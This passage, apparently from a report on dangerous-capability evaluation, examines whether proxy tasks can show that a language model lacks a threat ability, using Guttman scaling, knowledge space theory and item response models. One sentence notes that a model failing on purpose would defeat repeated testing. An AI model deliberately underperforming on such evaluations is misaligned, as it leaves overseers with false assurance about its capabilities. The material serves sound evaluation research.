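Even an order fixed in advance can fit the data by chance. In *Simple Statistical Methods for Scalogram Analysis*, Goodman developed tests of whether reproducibility exceeds what statistically independent items would produce. For language models, exceeding that baseline is weak evidence of a hierarchy, because some models are better than others at almost everything. In *Estimating chance reproducibility in Guttman Scaling*, Kenny and Rubin (1977) suggested a baseline that does not assume independence and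 accounts for both how many respondents pass each task and how many tasks each respondent passes.

Accounting for both makes the six-model result look unimpressive. Exactly 60 tables have the same row and column totals as the one above. Their average reproducibility is about 0.81, and 20 of them reach 0.867, the highest value possible with those totals. So a table drawn at random from the 60 would fit the order as well as the real results one time in three.

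The coefficient of reproducibility also depends on which models are tested. Linacre found in simulations that it hardly changes with the number of respondents or tasks, but rises when respondents vary more in ability or tasks vary more in difficulty. He concluded that reaching the usual 0.90 threshold implies a widely spread sample. Adding a few tiny models that fail every task and a few frontier models that pass every task would therefore raise the coefficient without testing the order, since neither group can produce a violation.

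### Loevinger's H for a whole scale

Jane Loevinger's H, which compares violations with chance, offers a partial repair. For a whole scale, it adds up the violations in every pair of tasks and divides by the total that independence predicts:

H = 1 − total observed violations/total expected violations

Among the six models, Model 4 produces one violation and Model 6 produces four because it passes B, C, D and E without A, for a total of five. Independent tasks with the same pass rates would produce seven violations on average, so H = 1 − 5/7 ≈ 0.29. The order of tied tasks does not affect the result.

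Model 6 at least scores worse than Model 4 on H. Swanborn, in *Maten voor de interne consistentie van de Guttmanschaal* (a Dutch article on measuring a Guttman scale's consistency), objects that H counts the same mistake several times. He finds H and Bert Green's index equally usable, but somewhat prefers Green's way of counting errors. Green mainly counts places where a respondent passes one task and fails the next easier one. That may suit an attitude scale, but counting every pair makes more sense for prerequisites, because each pair tests a separate claim that failing the easier task rules out passing the harder one.

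The Dutch political scientist Robert Mokken built a probabilistic version of Guttman's method around H, with room for errors in the data. His rules of thumb, as Swanborn and Stochl and colleagues give them, are:

- below 0.3: the tasks do not form a scale
- 0.3 to 0.4: weak scale
- 0.4 to 0.5: medium scale
- 0.5 or above: strong scale

The six models just miss the lowest threshold. But these thresholds are very lenient for a safety argument, since a "strong" scale can contain half as many violations as unrelated tasks would produce. Swanborn gives an example with nine questions and 123 respondents that has 208 violations, against 388 expected if the questions were unrelated. Its H is 0.46, which makes it a medium scale. Swanborn wonders whether the idea of a cumulative order still adds much to a simple count of positive answers when the data depart so far from that order.

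Mokken's thresholds apply to H, which Stochl and colleagues describe as a measure of how accurately a set of items ranks the *respondents*. A high H therefore suggests that the total score is a reasonable way to rank models. It does not establish that the *tasks* keep the same order for weak and strong models, a property psychometricians call invariant item ordering (see "Item response models: when a shared difficulty scale implies an order").

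A more basic reason not to rely on H for a whole scale is that the row and column totals determine it completely. In any pair, the number of violations equals the number of models that pass the harder task minus the number that pass both. The column totals give the first number. The row totals give the sum of the second over all pairs, because a model that passes s tasks passes both members of s(s − 1)/2 pairs, whichever tasks they are. For the six models, the two sums are 28 and 23, so there are five violations.

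All 60 tables with these totals therefore have an H of 0.29. One of them has the patterns 01000, 10100, 11100, 11010, 11111 and 11011. Both models that pass E in this table also pass A, so it contains no evidence against A as a prerequisite of E. The original table contains the dangerous violation, in which Model 6 passes E without A. This table nevertheless has the lower reproducibility, at only 0.73, and H does not distinguish the two.

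Calculating H for the pair of tasks that the safety argument depends on solves this problem. For A and E in the original table, H is −2, because there is one violation and the expected number under independence is 1/3.

Using H to select tasks can remove the evidence that they don't form a single order. In a Mokken analysis, each task also has its own H, calculated from the pairs that include it, and researchers usually drop tasks that score below 0.3. Task A scores −0.85. Without it, the remaining four tasks have an H of 0.79 and a reproducibility of 0.92, which makes them a strong scale by every convention above. Dropping A is reasonable for someone building a questionnaire, but a safety tester who did so would have deleted the proxy task that failed.

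Even when no tasks are dropped, estimates of H can be imprecise or inflated. H is a ratio, and *The Factor Structure of the Forms of Self-Criticising/Attacking & Self-Reassuring Scale* warns that its standard error can be large even in large samples, so an estimate just above a threshold means little. Direct dependence between items inflates H, as *Violations of local stochastic independence exaggerate scalability in Mokken scaling analysis* reports for a health questionnaire. With language models, two tasks might depend on each other because one contains the other, which is what a prerequisite test is meant to detect, or because they share a faulty tool that makes a model fail both.

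### An application to children's reasoning

Schidelko, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Do Theory of Mind and Mental Time Travel abilities build on joint cognitive foundations?*, used Guttman scaling on 120 children aged 3 to 8, 20 of each age. One series of three tasks tested theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others think. The easiest task was to predict where someone would look for an object that was moved while they were away. The hardest was to work out what a football coach thought a player believed about the coach's own wishes. A second series tested reasoning about other points in time. It progressed from reasoning about future possibilities, to reasoning about what would have happened if the past had been different, to anticipating regret.

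| | Theory of mind | Other points in time |
|---|---|---|
| Children who fit the scale | 100 of 120 (83%) | 102 of 120 (85%) |
| Reproducibility | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Scalability | 0.66 | 0.72 |

These coefficients match the formulas above. With three tasks, each child who does not fit the order adds two mismatches. The 20 such children in theory of mind therefore produce 40 mismatches in 360 cells, which gives a coefficient of 1 − 40/360 ≈ 0.89.

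Based on the published pass rates, about 89 of 120 children would fit the theory-of-mind scale even if its three tasks were independent. For the other series, about 85 would fit by chance. Both actual results are better than chance, but the 83% for theory of mind is much less impressive next to a baseline of 74%.

Some of the misfits may be lucky passes. The hardest theory-of-mind task was a single question with two possible answers, so a child who guessed had an even chance of passing. The other two tasks each required correct answers to two questions. Among the 3-year-olds, 35% passed the hardest task, as many as passed the easiest and more than the 25% who passed the middle one. Schidelko and colleagues acknowledge the problem of guessing. Age may also be a common cause of passing the tasks, since older children do better at most things.

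Related studies show that such an order can depend on who takes the test and how. In *The Mind Behind the Message*, Peterson, Wellman and Slaughter tested 184 children with typical development, deafness, autism or Asperger syndrome. They added understanding sarcasm to an established five-step scale, and it remained the sixth step in every group. But children with autism passed some of the tasks in a different order, as earlier work had also found. An order found in one model family might likewise fail in another.

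*Skalierung von "Theory of Mind"-Aufgaben*, a German replication with 107 children, found that the scale fitted better when the children took the tasks in order of difficulty. *Scaling of Advanced Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, which covers three studies of children aged 8 to 10, found that more advanced tasks split into three separate abilities rather than forming a single scale. An order proven on tasks that many models pass may likewise not extend to a threat task that almost none can do.

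### What exists for AI models

No published study appears to have used Guttman scaling to test a proposed order of tasks across AI models. Researchers have applied related statistics to benchmark results, but mostly to find faulty questions.

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, looked for flawed questions in nine benchmarks. They assumed that each benchmark measures a single ability, which implies that results on any two of its questions should correlate positively. They flagged questions that broke this rule, partly with a scalability score related to H, and asked experts to check them. In the best case, 84% of the flagged questions had evident flaws. Removing the invalid questions from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, moved DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest place to second-highest.

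Hardy and colleagues compared how well Loevinger's H for single questions and many other statistics detect bad questions. They drew repeated samples of 50 models and 200 questions from each of three benchmarks. Their own measure had the best average rank. It is based on how well one result predicts another, without assuming a linear relationship.

Both studies assume a single order, which is what a hierarchy test has to examine. A sound question that breaks the expected order may be evidence that the order is wrong. Even in the best case reported by Truong and colleagues, about one flagged question in six had no evident flaw, and those questions would be a good place to look for real exceptions to the order.

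*Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (2025) comes closer to testing for a Guttman scale. It examines whether each model's right and wrong answers on a medical topic follow the expected order of difficulty, using a statistic that flags improbable patterns. Flagged cases occurred at all levels of accuracy but were much more common among weak models. The weak models with the most improbable patterns had often correctly answered three or more questions that fewer than 20% of models got right. The paper attributes this mainly to models' sensitivity to question format. If so, many of the apparent violations are slips or lucky passes, which testers could check by asking the same questions in a different format.

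## Knowledge space theory: testing branching prerequisites

Tasks often fail to form a single order because abilities branch. Two skills can build on a third but not on each other, as C and D might in the six-model table. A Guttman scale must then count some correct results as errors. Knowledge space theory replaces the single order with a list of the combinations of abilities that can occur. The mathematician Jean-Paul Doignon and the psychologist Jean-Claude Falmagne introduced it in 1985 to identify exactly which problems a student can solve, which a test score does not show.

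### States and prerequisites

Doignon and Falmagne (2015), in *Knowledge Spaces and Learning Spaces*, call the full set of tasks the *domain*. A *knowledge state*, or state, is the set of tasks that a person or model can do. It matches the solved set when there are no slips or lucky passes. The possible states form a *knowledge structure*, which always includes the empty set and the whole domain.

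Prerequisites determine which states are possible. Falmagne, Doignon and colleagues (1990), in *Introduction to Knowledge Spaces*, describe them with a *surmise relation*, which links task b to task d if a tester who sees someone do d can infer that they can also do b. The inference need not be logical. In one of their examples, a student who can name five Supreme Court justices can most likely name the vice president too. The surmise relation therefore means that people in a given population who can do d can also do b, which is a weaker claim than that doing d requires being able to do b.

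The relation is transitive, so if c requires b and b requires a, then c requires a. Every task also counts as its own prerequisite. A relation with these two properties is a *quasi-order*. It is also a *partial order* if no two different tasks are prerequisites of each other. A set of tasks is *closed under prerequisites* if it includes every prerequisite of every task in it. The possible states are the closed sets.

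Suppose a security test has four tasks:

- **a**: find a flaw in a server's software
- **b**: obtain an employee's password
- **c**: take over an administrator's machine, which requires both a and b
- **d**: read an employee's email, which requires b

Four tasks have 2^4 = 16 possible solved sets, of which eight are closed under prerequisites:

∅, {a}, {b}, {a,b}, {b,d}, {a,b,c}, {a,b,d}, {a,b,c,d}

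The other eight sets contain c but lack a or b, or contain d but lack b. A single order of the four tasks would allow only five sets, so it would exclude at least three of the sets these prerequisites allow.

### When there are two routes to the harder task

Now suppose that a flaw in the mail server also gives access to the email. Task d then requires a *or* b, and a model can have the state {a,d}. Nine sets are possible:

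∅, {a}, {b}, {a,b}, {a,d}, {b,d}, {a,b,c}, {a,b,d}, {a,b,c,d}

Neither a nor b is now a prerequisite of d, because the state {a,d} contains d without b, and the state {b,d} contains d without a. Their intersection, {d}, is not a state, because a model needs at least one of a and b to have d.

No surmise relation can describe these nine states. Garrett Birkhoff published a theorem in 1937 showing that a quasi-order always produces a structure in which the union and the intersection of any two states are also states. Doignon and Falmagne therefore drop the condition on intersections and call the resulting structure a *knowledge space*. They keep the condition on unions because, if students keep learning from one another, one of them might eventually know everything the group knows.

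It is less obvious that one language model can always combine the abilities of two others, since training in one skill can erase another. But assuming that it can does not weaken an argument that a model lacks an ability, because if no existing state contains d without a or b, no union of those states does either.

If reading the email is the threat task, the second route changes what a failed proxy task rules out:

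| Tasks the model cannot do | Possible states if d requires b | Possible states if d requires a or b |
|---|---|---|
| b | ∅, {a} | ∅, {a}, **{a,d}** |
| a | ∅, {b}, **{b,d}** | ∅, {b}, **{b,d}** |
| a and b | ∅ | ∅ |

A developer who thinks that d requires b will test only b. A model whose state is {a,d} fails that test, so the developer will wrongly conclude that it cannot do d. If either a or b can serve as the prerequisite for d, the developer must test both, and can rule out d only if the model fails both. If the model passes a but fails b, its state could be {a} or {a,d}, and these two tests cannot distinguish between them.

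An average score over both routes can hide this problem. If a suite has ten tasks for each route, a model that passes every task on one route and none on the other scores 50%. It would fall below a 60% threshold even though it could read the email.

Each route may also require several tasks. Doignon and Falmagne give an example from the algebra course of ALEKS, a commercial tutoring system based on the theory. To graph a line from its equation, a student must be able to plot a point, add integers, multiply a decimal by a whole number and find equivalent fractions. The student must also be able to either graph integer functions or do two kinds of algebraic manipulation. A student who cannot plot a point therefore cannot graph the line by either route, but one who cannot graph integer functions could still do so by the other route. The best proxy is therefore a task that every route requires.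 If there is none, testers can rule out the target task only if the model fails at least one required task from each route.

This works only if testers know every route, so Barnett and Thiergart's objection about unanticipated paths still applies.

### Where the structure comes from

Experts can supply the prerequisites, but few could list thousands of possible states. Falmagne and colleagues ask an experienced teacher whether a student who has failed one problem is practically certain to fail another. Each "yes" removes every set of solved problems that contains the second problem without the first. A computer skips questions whose answers follow from earlier ones, so for 24 algebra problems the teacher needed to answer only 196 of the 552 possible questions. Those answers reduced 16,777,216 possible sets to 949 states.

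These questions about pairs cannot detect alternative routes, so the teacher next judges whether a student who has failed *every* problem in a group will also fail another problem. For the 24 algebra problems, this cut the 949 states to 312, and the whole session took the teacher about seven hours. An inability argument relies on the same kind of claim, that a model which fails every proxy task will also fail the threat task. Doignon and Falmagne consider experts less reliable on groups than on pairs, which is a reason for caution when a red team vouches for a whole suite of proxies.

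For questions about groups of tasks, ALEKS uses student data in place of experts. It infers a "yes" if, among students who fail both r and t, the share who also fail task q exceeds a chosen threshold. This rule would be unreliable for threat tasks. If only 2% of models can do the threat task, about 98% of those that fail any unrelated task will fail the threat task too. A threshold of 95% would then make almost every task look like a prerequisite for the threat task.

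*Item tree analysis* looks for prerequisites in a results table, without expert judgments. *ITA 2.0*, an article on software for the method, describes the aim as finding rules of the form "everyone who passes j also passes i". J. F. J. van Leeuwe developed the original method in 1974, and Martin Schrepp published an inductive version in 1999. Schrepp's version counts the violations of each possible rule and builds several candidate quasi-orders. The first allows only rules with no violations, and later ones allow more. The method keeps the candidate that best predicts the observed numbers of violations. A related program by Sargin and Uenlue, *mini_iita*, chooses among quasi-orders that the user supplies, so testers could use it to compare hierarchies proposed by different experts.

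Because item tree analysis produces a quasi-order, it cannot find that d requires a or b. It would either report that d has no prerequisite or treat real exceptions as noise and report a false prerequisite. *MCAR-IITA* extends the method to tables with gaps, but "MCAR" stands for "missing completely at random". Gaps in AI results are rarely random, because developers sometimes skip the hardest tests for models they already consider weak, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5 Instant.

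A theory of the skills behind each task can also supply the structure. In *Multi-method validation of the new computerized test of fluid intelligence MatriKS*, de Chiusole, Epifania and colleagues (2026) did this for a test in which children complete patterns of shapes. They listed 11 rules used to build the patterns and assumed that a child can solve a puzzle only by recognising every rule in it. For 38 puzzles, this gave 117 possible states. They fixed this structure before seeing the answers, which makes for a fairer test of it.

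### Checking a structure against results

The simplest check is to count violations. When a and b are alternative routes to d, a violation is a model that passes d but fails both a and b. Suppose that 12 of 40 models pass d and that four fail both a and b. If d were unrelated to the other tasks, the expected number of violations would be 12 × 4/40 = 1.2, and there would be none about 22% of the time. A table with no violations is therefore weak evidence for the rule. Each route added to the rule leaves fewer models that fail all the routes, so adding enough routes can remove every violation.

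Another check measures how far each solved set is from the nearest permitted state. *Knowledge Space Theory* (Stahl and Hockemeyer, 2026), a guide to a software package, describes the *distance agreement coefficient*, which divides the average distance in the data by the average over all possible solved sets. In the nine-state example, arbitrary results would on average be only 0.5 tasks from a permitted state, so a small distance in the data means little without this comparison. The comparison is also lenient because it treats every solved set as equally likely. Real results would usually have a smaller average distance simply because some tasks are easier than others.

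Neither check separates slips and lucky passes from real exceptions. The standard tool for that is the *basic local independence model*, which treats the true state as hidden and the results as a noisy version of it. The probability of observing a solved set R is

P(R) = Σ π(K) × P(R | K), summed over all states K

where π(K) is the share of models in state K. The other term, P(R | K), is the probability that a model in state K produces the results R. It is the product of one factor for each task, where β is the task's slip rate and η is its lucky-pass rate:

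| | Model passes | Model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Task is in the model's state | 1 − β | β |
| Task is not in the model's state | η | 1 − η |

Multiplying the factors assumes *local independence*, meaning that once the state is known, an error on one task does not make an error on another more or less likely. A faulty tool shared by several tasks would break this assumption.

Take the eight-state structure, in which d requires b, and suppose that a model passes only a and d. This is a violation. If every task has a slip rate of 10% and a lucky-pass rate of 5%, a model in state {a,b,d} would produce this result with probability

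0.9 × 0.1 × 0.95 × 0.9 ≈ 0.077

because it passes a, slips on b, fails c as expected and passes d. A model in state {a} would need a lucky pass on d, and the probability is about 0.041. If all eight states are equally common, the total over all states is 0.017, so about one model in 58 should show this violation. Bayes' theorem then gives a 69% chance that such a model can in fact do b and merely slipped.

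Researchers have to estimate the error rates and the share of AI models in each state from the data. Most use maximum likelihood, which finds the values that make the observed results most probable. A computer starts with a guess, calculates how likely each test-taker is to be in each state, uses those probabilities to update the guess, and repeats until the values settle. Researchers then compare how often each pattern occurs with how often the fitted model predicts it. Most patterns never occur in a long test, so de Chiusole and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets from their fitted model to find out how large a mismatch chance alone would produce.

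### How error rates can rescue a false structure

If the error rates are free to take any value, the basic local independence model can fit a structure that is false. Suppose that 100 models attempt tasks b and d, that the two tasks are unrelated, and that half the models pass each. Twenty-five models pass both, 25 pass only b, 25 pass only d, and 25 fail both. Someone nevertheless claims that b is a prerequisite of d. The 25 models that pass only d ought to sink this claim, but at least two sets of estimates reproduce all four numbers exactly:

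| | Blame slips on b | Blame lucky passes on d |
|---|---|---|
| Slip rate on b | 50% | 0% |
| Lucky-pass rate on d | 0% | 50% |
| Models able to do b | 100 | 50 |
| Models able to do d | **50** | **0** |

If d is the threat task, half the AI models are dangerous under one set of estimates and none are under the other, and the data cannot show which set is right. Statisticians call a statistical model with this problem *unidentifiable*. Both sets also pass the standard check on a task's reliability, which requires its slip rate and lucky-pass rate to add up to less than 1.

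Adding tasks does not necessarily help. The eight-state structure has seven free state probabilities and eight error rates, or 15 unknowns in total. The 16 possible solved sets supply only 15 independent proportions, leaving none to test the structure. The nine-state structure has 16 unknowns, so it cannot be identifiable.

For larger tests, de Chiusole and colleagues recommend repeating the estimation from many starting points, because an unidentifiable model will produce different estimates each time. In their study, the estimates of every error rate agreed to within 0.003 across 1,000 runs. This agreement means the data determine the estimates, but the structure may still be wrong.

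Measuring the error rates separately is a better safeguard. ALEKS sometimes asks a student two versions of the same problem in one assessment, and its researchers estimated slip rates from students who got at least one right. AI testers can run a model as often as they like. If a model can do b but slips half the time, the chance that it fails ten independent attempts is about 1 in 1,000. But a model that misreads the question every time, or fails on purpose, will fail all ten even if it can do b.

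### How the theory performs on people

Falmagne and colleagues tested five problems on 497 students at a Manhattan high school, using 100 to refine the structure and 397 to test it. The problems ranged from a long multiplication to a word problem about ages. The final structure had nine states and four learning paths. It fitted well, with a chi-square of 3.5 on two degrees of freedom, which means a correct model would fit at least this badly about 17% of the time. They also tested each of the four paths as a single order and strongly rejected all four.

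This is good evidence that prerequisites can branch even among five school maths problems, but the particular branches are much less certain. In the nine-state structure, a student who can multiply decimals must be able to do either long multiplication or multiplication of fractions. The data from 397 students ruled out a single order, but they did not reject a simpler structure in which long multiplication is always required, so they did not establish two routes to multiplying decimals.

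The fit also depended on high slip rates, from 13% to 44%. Falmagne and colleagues suggest that students were short of time, since they had 40 minutes for 24 problems. That is plausible, but slip rates this high could also conceal real exceptions. The researchers also simplified the structure in several steps using the same 397 students, so the final version's good fit did not independently confirm it.

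The 117-state structure that de Chiusole and colleagues built also fitted their results from 568 children (p = 0.15). A model with a single scale of ability fitted adequately only after they dropped 24 of the 38 puzzles, partly because some were too easy to guess. The branching structure kept every puzzle but treated many correct answers as lucky guesses, including nine of the 18 from one four-year-old. That child's estimated state excluded 28 puzzles, each with at least five possible answers, so blind guessing would have produced fewer than six correct answers among these on average. De Chiusole and colleagues acknowledge that some children may have solved puzzles without recognising all the rules.

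ALEKS provides evidence on a far larger scale. In *A practical perspective on knowledge space theory* (2021), Cosyn, Uzun and colleagues, who work for the company behind ALEKS, analysed about 2.8 million assessments from the ALEKS college placement test. The test covers 314 types of problem and has about 10^23 possible states, but it estimates a student's state from at most 29 questions. Each student also gets one randomly chosen extra problem, which does not affect the estimate. Students solved 84% of the extra problems that ALEKS had placed inside their state and 10% of those it had placed outside. ALEKS left 17% of problems unclassified, and students solved 45% of those.

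These predictions are useful, but a common cause such as general mathematical ability could account for much of their accuracy. Doignon and Falmagne argue that ALEKS predicts answers better than a conventional test, citing a correlation of 0.67 against an average of about 0.36 for a Californian algebra test. This comparison favors ALEKS because its correlation pools all the problems, while the Californian figure averages separate correlations for each question. On another measure, pooling alone raised the ALEKS correlation from a median of 0.43 to 0.58.

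ALEKS also recommends problems whose prerequisites a student has already met. Students learned between 81% and 94% of the problems they attempted, depending on the course, which suggests that students who have the listed prerequisites are usually ready for the next problem. A safety argument depends on the reverse claim, that those who *lack* a prerequisite cannot do the harder task. The success rate cannot test this claim because ALEKS does not normally offer students problems they are supposedly unready for.

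The extra problems bear on that question more directly, and they reveal a weakness in the basic local independence model. The model assumes a constant lucky-pass rate for each problem, so students should solve a problem equally often however far it lies beyond their state. Instead, they solved about 27% of the problems just outside their state and almost none of the most distant ones. Most ALEKS problems require a written answer, so guessing cannot explain the 27%. Cosyn, Uzun and colleagues caution that errors in the estimated states or in the structure itself may explain part of the pattern. For AI, this suggests that failure on a proxy task is stronger evidence that a model will fail the threat task when the threat task lies many steps beyond the proxy than when it lies one step beyond.

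### Too few models for a full fit

Even the smaller studies of people had hundreds of participants. The 117-state structure has 116 free state probabilities and 76 error rates, so the study had about three children for each unknown. Five problems have 32 possible sets of solved problems. Falmagne and colleagues considered 397 students too few to estimate how often each set occurred, so they merged the sets into 18 groups.

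AI results tables are usually much smaller. OpenAI's cyber-range table had four models, and Hardy and colleagues worked with samples of 50 in their study of faulty benchmark questions. Public leaderboards list thousands of open models, but many are modified copies of a few originals and may share the same gaps. (A 2026 study that applied knowledge space theory to language models appears in the later section "Whether language models that pass harder questions also pass the easier ones".)

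With 50 models, testers could not reliably estimate the share of models in each knowledge state for more than a handful of tasks. They could still list the permitted states in advance and look for models whose set of solved tasks is not on the list. If a violation persists across repeated runs, it could refute a prerequisite without any statistical fitting.

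## Item response models: when a shared difficulty scale implies an order

Fifty language models are too few to estimate how common each knowledge state is, but they may be enough to fit an item response model, a statistical model that places every test-taker and every task (or *item*) on one scale. Fitting it requires estimating one number for each test-taker and one or two for each task, which is only 60 or 70 numbers for 50 language models and ten tasks. Researchers have fitted such models to the benchmark results of thousands of language models. The resulting scale implies an order of tasks only under strict conditions, and even then some results can violate that order.

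### How ability and difficulty give a pass rate

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published the simplest version in 1960. It gives each language model an *ability*, θ, and each task a *difficulty*, b. The probability of a pass depends only on the difference between them:

P(pass) = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − b))

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty passes half the time. Each extra point of ability, called a logit, multiplies the odds of passing by e, or about 2.7.

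Suppose an AI model has an ability of 0, the easier task has a difficulty of −1 and the harder one has a difficulty of +1. Under the Rasch model, the AI model passes the easier task 73% of the time and the harder one 27% of the time. The Rasch model also assumes local independence, meaning that once an AI model's ability is known, its result on one task doesn't help predict its result on another. So even when this AI model passes the harder task, it still fails the easier one 27% of the time.

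The two-parameter version gives each task a *discrimination*, a, which measures how sharply the pass rate rises with ability:

P(pass) = 1/(1 + e^−a(θ − b))

Raising the discrimination of both tasks makes violations rarer. For the same model and the same two difficulties:

| Discrimination | Passes easier task | Passes harder task | Fails easier task after passing harder one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 27% |
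| 2 | 88% | 12% | 12% |
| 4 | 98% | 2% | 2% |
| Infinite | 100% | 0% | never happens |

The bottom row is a Guttman scale. With infinite discrimination, a model passes every task below its ability and fails every task above it.

The cause of the 27% failure rate in the top row matters for a safety argument. Every model of ability 0 may be able to do the easier task but slip on 27% of attempts, in which case repeated attempts would reveal the ability in all of them. Alternatively, only 73% of the models at this level may be able to do the task. Some models would then be able to do the harder task without the easier one, so the easier task would not be a prerequisite. A results table with one attempt per cell cannot distinguish between these explanations.

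### Telling a prerequisite from a common ability

When models vary in ability, those that pass a hard task tend to have above-average ability, so fewer of them fail an easier task than if all models had the same average ability. Suppose equal numbers of models have abilities of −2, 0 and 2, and two tasks have difficulties of −1 and 1 and a discrimination of 1. About 14% of the models that pass the harder task then fail the easier one. Loevinger's H is 0.61, so the two tasks form a strong scale by Mokken's rules of thumb, even though neither depends on the other.

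Local independence, the assumption that results on different tasks are independent among models of equal ability, rules out prerequisites unless ability alone determines each result. If the harder task required the easier one, then among models of equal ability, those that passed the harder task would pass the easier one more often than those that failed it. Passing the harder task while failing the easier one would therefore be rarer than ability alone predicts.

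This suggests a better baseline than the one behind H, which assumes that the two tasks are unrelated. With 30 models at each of the three ability levels, ability alone would produce about 4.2 violations on average, and would produce none only about 1.3% of the time. A table of 90 models with no violations would therefore be good evidence that something besides a single ability connects the two tasks. With ten models at each level, the expected number of violations is 1.4, and a table with none would occur by chance 23% of the time.

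Testers would have to estimate each model's ability from other tasks, which adds error. A shortage of violations might also come from a second skill that both tasks use, or from a shared answer format. Still, the comparison rules out the most obvious rival explanation, that strong models are better at everything.

### When the order of tasks changes with ability

Difficulty numbers can suggest an order that does not hold for all models. Suppose task A has a discrimination of 0.5 and a difficulty of 0, while task B has a discrimination of 2 and a difficulty of 0.5. B has the higher difficulty, but it is harder only for models with an ability below 0.67:

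| Ability | Passes A | Passes B | Harder task |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 38% | 5% | B |
| 0 | 50% | 27% | B |
| 0.67 | 58% | 58% | neither |
| 2 | 73% | 95% | A |

The curves cross where a₁(θ − b₁) = a₂(θ − b₂), which here means 0.5θ = 2θ − 1. The curves of any two tasks with different discriminations cross somewhere, though the crossing may lie beyond the ability of any real model. Rasch curves never cross, because every task has the same discrimination.

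If A is the proxy task and B the threat task, testers who study weak models will conclude that the threat task is much harder. But a model with an ability of 2 would pass the threat task 95% of the time and fail the proxy 27% of the time. Low discrimination often means success depends on something other than the ability in question, such as handling an awkward answer format. A badly designed proxy is therefore especially likely to be one that strong models keep failing.

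Tasks have *invariant item ordering* if they can be ranked from easy to hard so that no model, at any level of ability, has a better chance on a harder task than on an easier one. The two-parameter version does not guarantee this. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this version does guarantee a consistent order of models, in which a model with more ability has a better chance on every task. A developer can therefore rank models consistently even if the order of task difficulty changes with ability.

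Robert Mokken's *double monotonicity* model gives the conditions for both rankings without assuming a particular formula. It requires that a single ability explains the results, local independence holds, each task's pass rate never falls as ability rises, and the pass-rate curves of different tasks never cross. The Rasch model meets all four conditions.

Researchers check that a task's curve rises by grouping test-takers by *rest score*, their total on all the other tasks, and comparing pass rates across the groups. *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model Dependency Scale* (2026) describes this procedure for a survey of people who use chatbots. A curve that falls may mean the question is faulty. In their study of bad benchmark questions, Hardy and colleagues note that test-takers of middling ability can outperform strong ones when a question is ambiguous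 or badly graded.

To check for crossings, researchers then take each pair of tasks, leave both out of the rest score, and compare their pass rates within each group. In the example above, a low-scoring group might pass A 38% of the time and B 5%, while a high-scoring group passes A 73% of the time and B 95%. The reversal counts against invariant ordering if it is too large to be due to chance. Researchers also calculate Loevinger's H with the rows and columns of the results table swapped, which measures how consistent the order of task difficulty is across test-takers.

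Passing these checks would not establish inclusion, because the two Rasch tasks with difficulties of −1 and +1 have an invariant order and still produce violations.

### When the order differs between model families

A task may be harder for one group of test-takers than for another group of the same ability. Psychometricians call this *differential item functioning*. In the Rasch formula, it is an extra difficulty, d, that applies only to one model family:

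P(pass) = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − b − d))

Suppose the proxy has a difficulty of −1 and the threat task a difficulty of +1. One developer filters hacking exercises out of its training data, which makes the proxy 2.5 points harder for its models but doesn't change the difficulty of the threat task. At an ability of 1, other developers' models pass the proxy 88% of the time and the threat task 50% of the time. This developer's models of the same ability pass the threat task just as often, but the proxy only 38% of the time. An order that testers established on other developers' models would therefore be wrong for this developer's models.

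The Mantel–Haenszel test checks for such differences by comparing model families within groups of models of similar ability. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, applied it to MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. Using results from 1,000 open-weight models, they compared three families with 319 Llama models. The test flagged 30% of the questions as functioning differently for Yi models, 43% for Mixtral and 45% for Solar. The rate was about seven percentage points higher for science and mathematics questions than for the rest.

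Whether a flagged question changes places with another in the difficulty order depends on how far apart their difficulties are. A single ability otherwise describes these models well. When Paquin and Jain gave each model separate abilities for scientific and other subjects, the two abilities had a correlation of 0.965. So models can be easy to rank overall even when the relative difficulty of questions differs between families.

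Difficulties also change between generations of models. Paquin and Jain estimated them separately for 99 early models, such as Pythia and Llama 2, and 606 more recent ones, such as Llama 3 and Qwen2. The two sets correlated at 0.832, whereas measurement error alone would have limited the correlation to 0.967. If the difficulties are roughly normally distributed, about 19% of all pairs of questions change order between generations, compared with the 8% expected from measurement error. This is a problem for inability arguments, which usually rely on results from older models to interpret a new model's failures.

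Some differences between model families might reflect secondary skills. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, tried to rule out this explanation. They studied Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi models on five benchmarks, with 1,823 to 5,000 models per benchmark. They first accounted for each model's strengths on many dimensions, without using family labels, and then looked for any advantage a family still had on particular questions.

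Zheng and Yang tested whether these advantages were real by dividing the models into two halves with no owner in common. Family effects in the two halves typically correlated at 0.31 to 0.59, depending on the benchmark. Among questions whose effects ranked in the largest 20% in both halves, 44% to 73% favoured the same family in each. Two language models labelled the content of the questions, but no broad topic or skill in their labels explained the pattern. Zheng and Yang inferred families from model names and acknowledge that some differences in capability may remain. For a test of task order, the cause of the differences matters less than their recurrence in models not used to find them.

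Zheng and Yang's main result also bears on arguments that rank models instead of using a proxy, such as OpenAI's reason for skipping the self-improvement tests on GPT-5.5 Instant. They rescored each benchmark using the half of its questions with the smallest family effects. Only 2.5% to 4.2% of comparisons between models from different families reversed. But on four of the five benchmarks, 31% to 47% of the pairs that had been within one percentage point of each other reversed. Rescoring with random selections of equally many questions, matched for topic and difficulty, reversed only 11% to 25% of these close pairs. A large gap in general capability is therefore fairly safe to rely on, but a narrow one may depend on which questions the benchmark contains.

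The language of the prompt can also change the order of difficulty. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared English questions with their translations. On average, 48% of the questions in MGSM, a set of school maths problems, functioned differently in the other language, as did 32% of those in MMLU. The average shift in difficulty was 1.14 points on MGSM and 1.50 on MMLU. A task that becomes 1.5 points harder in translation will become harder than any task that was less than 1.5 points above it and did not shift. Testers who run a proxy only in English may learn little about a threat carried out in Swahili, which had the highest rate of such differences on MMLU, at 69%.

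### When one skill can stand in for another

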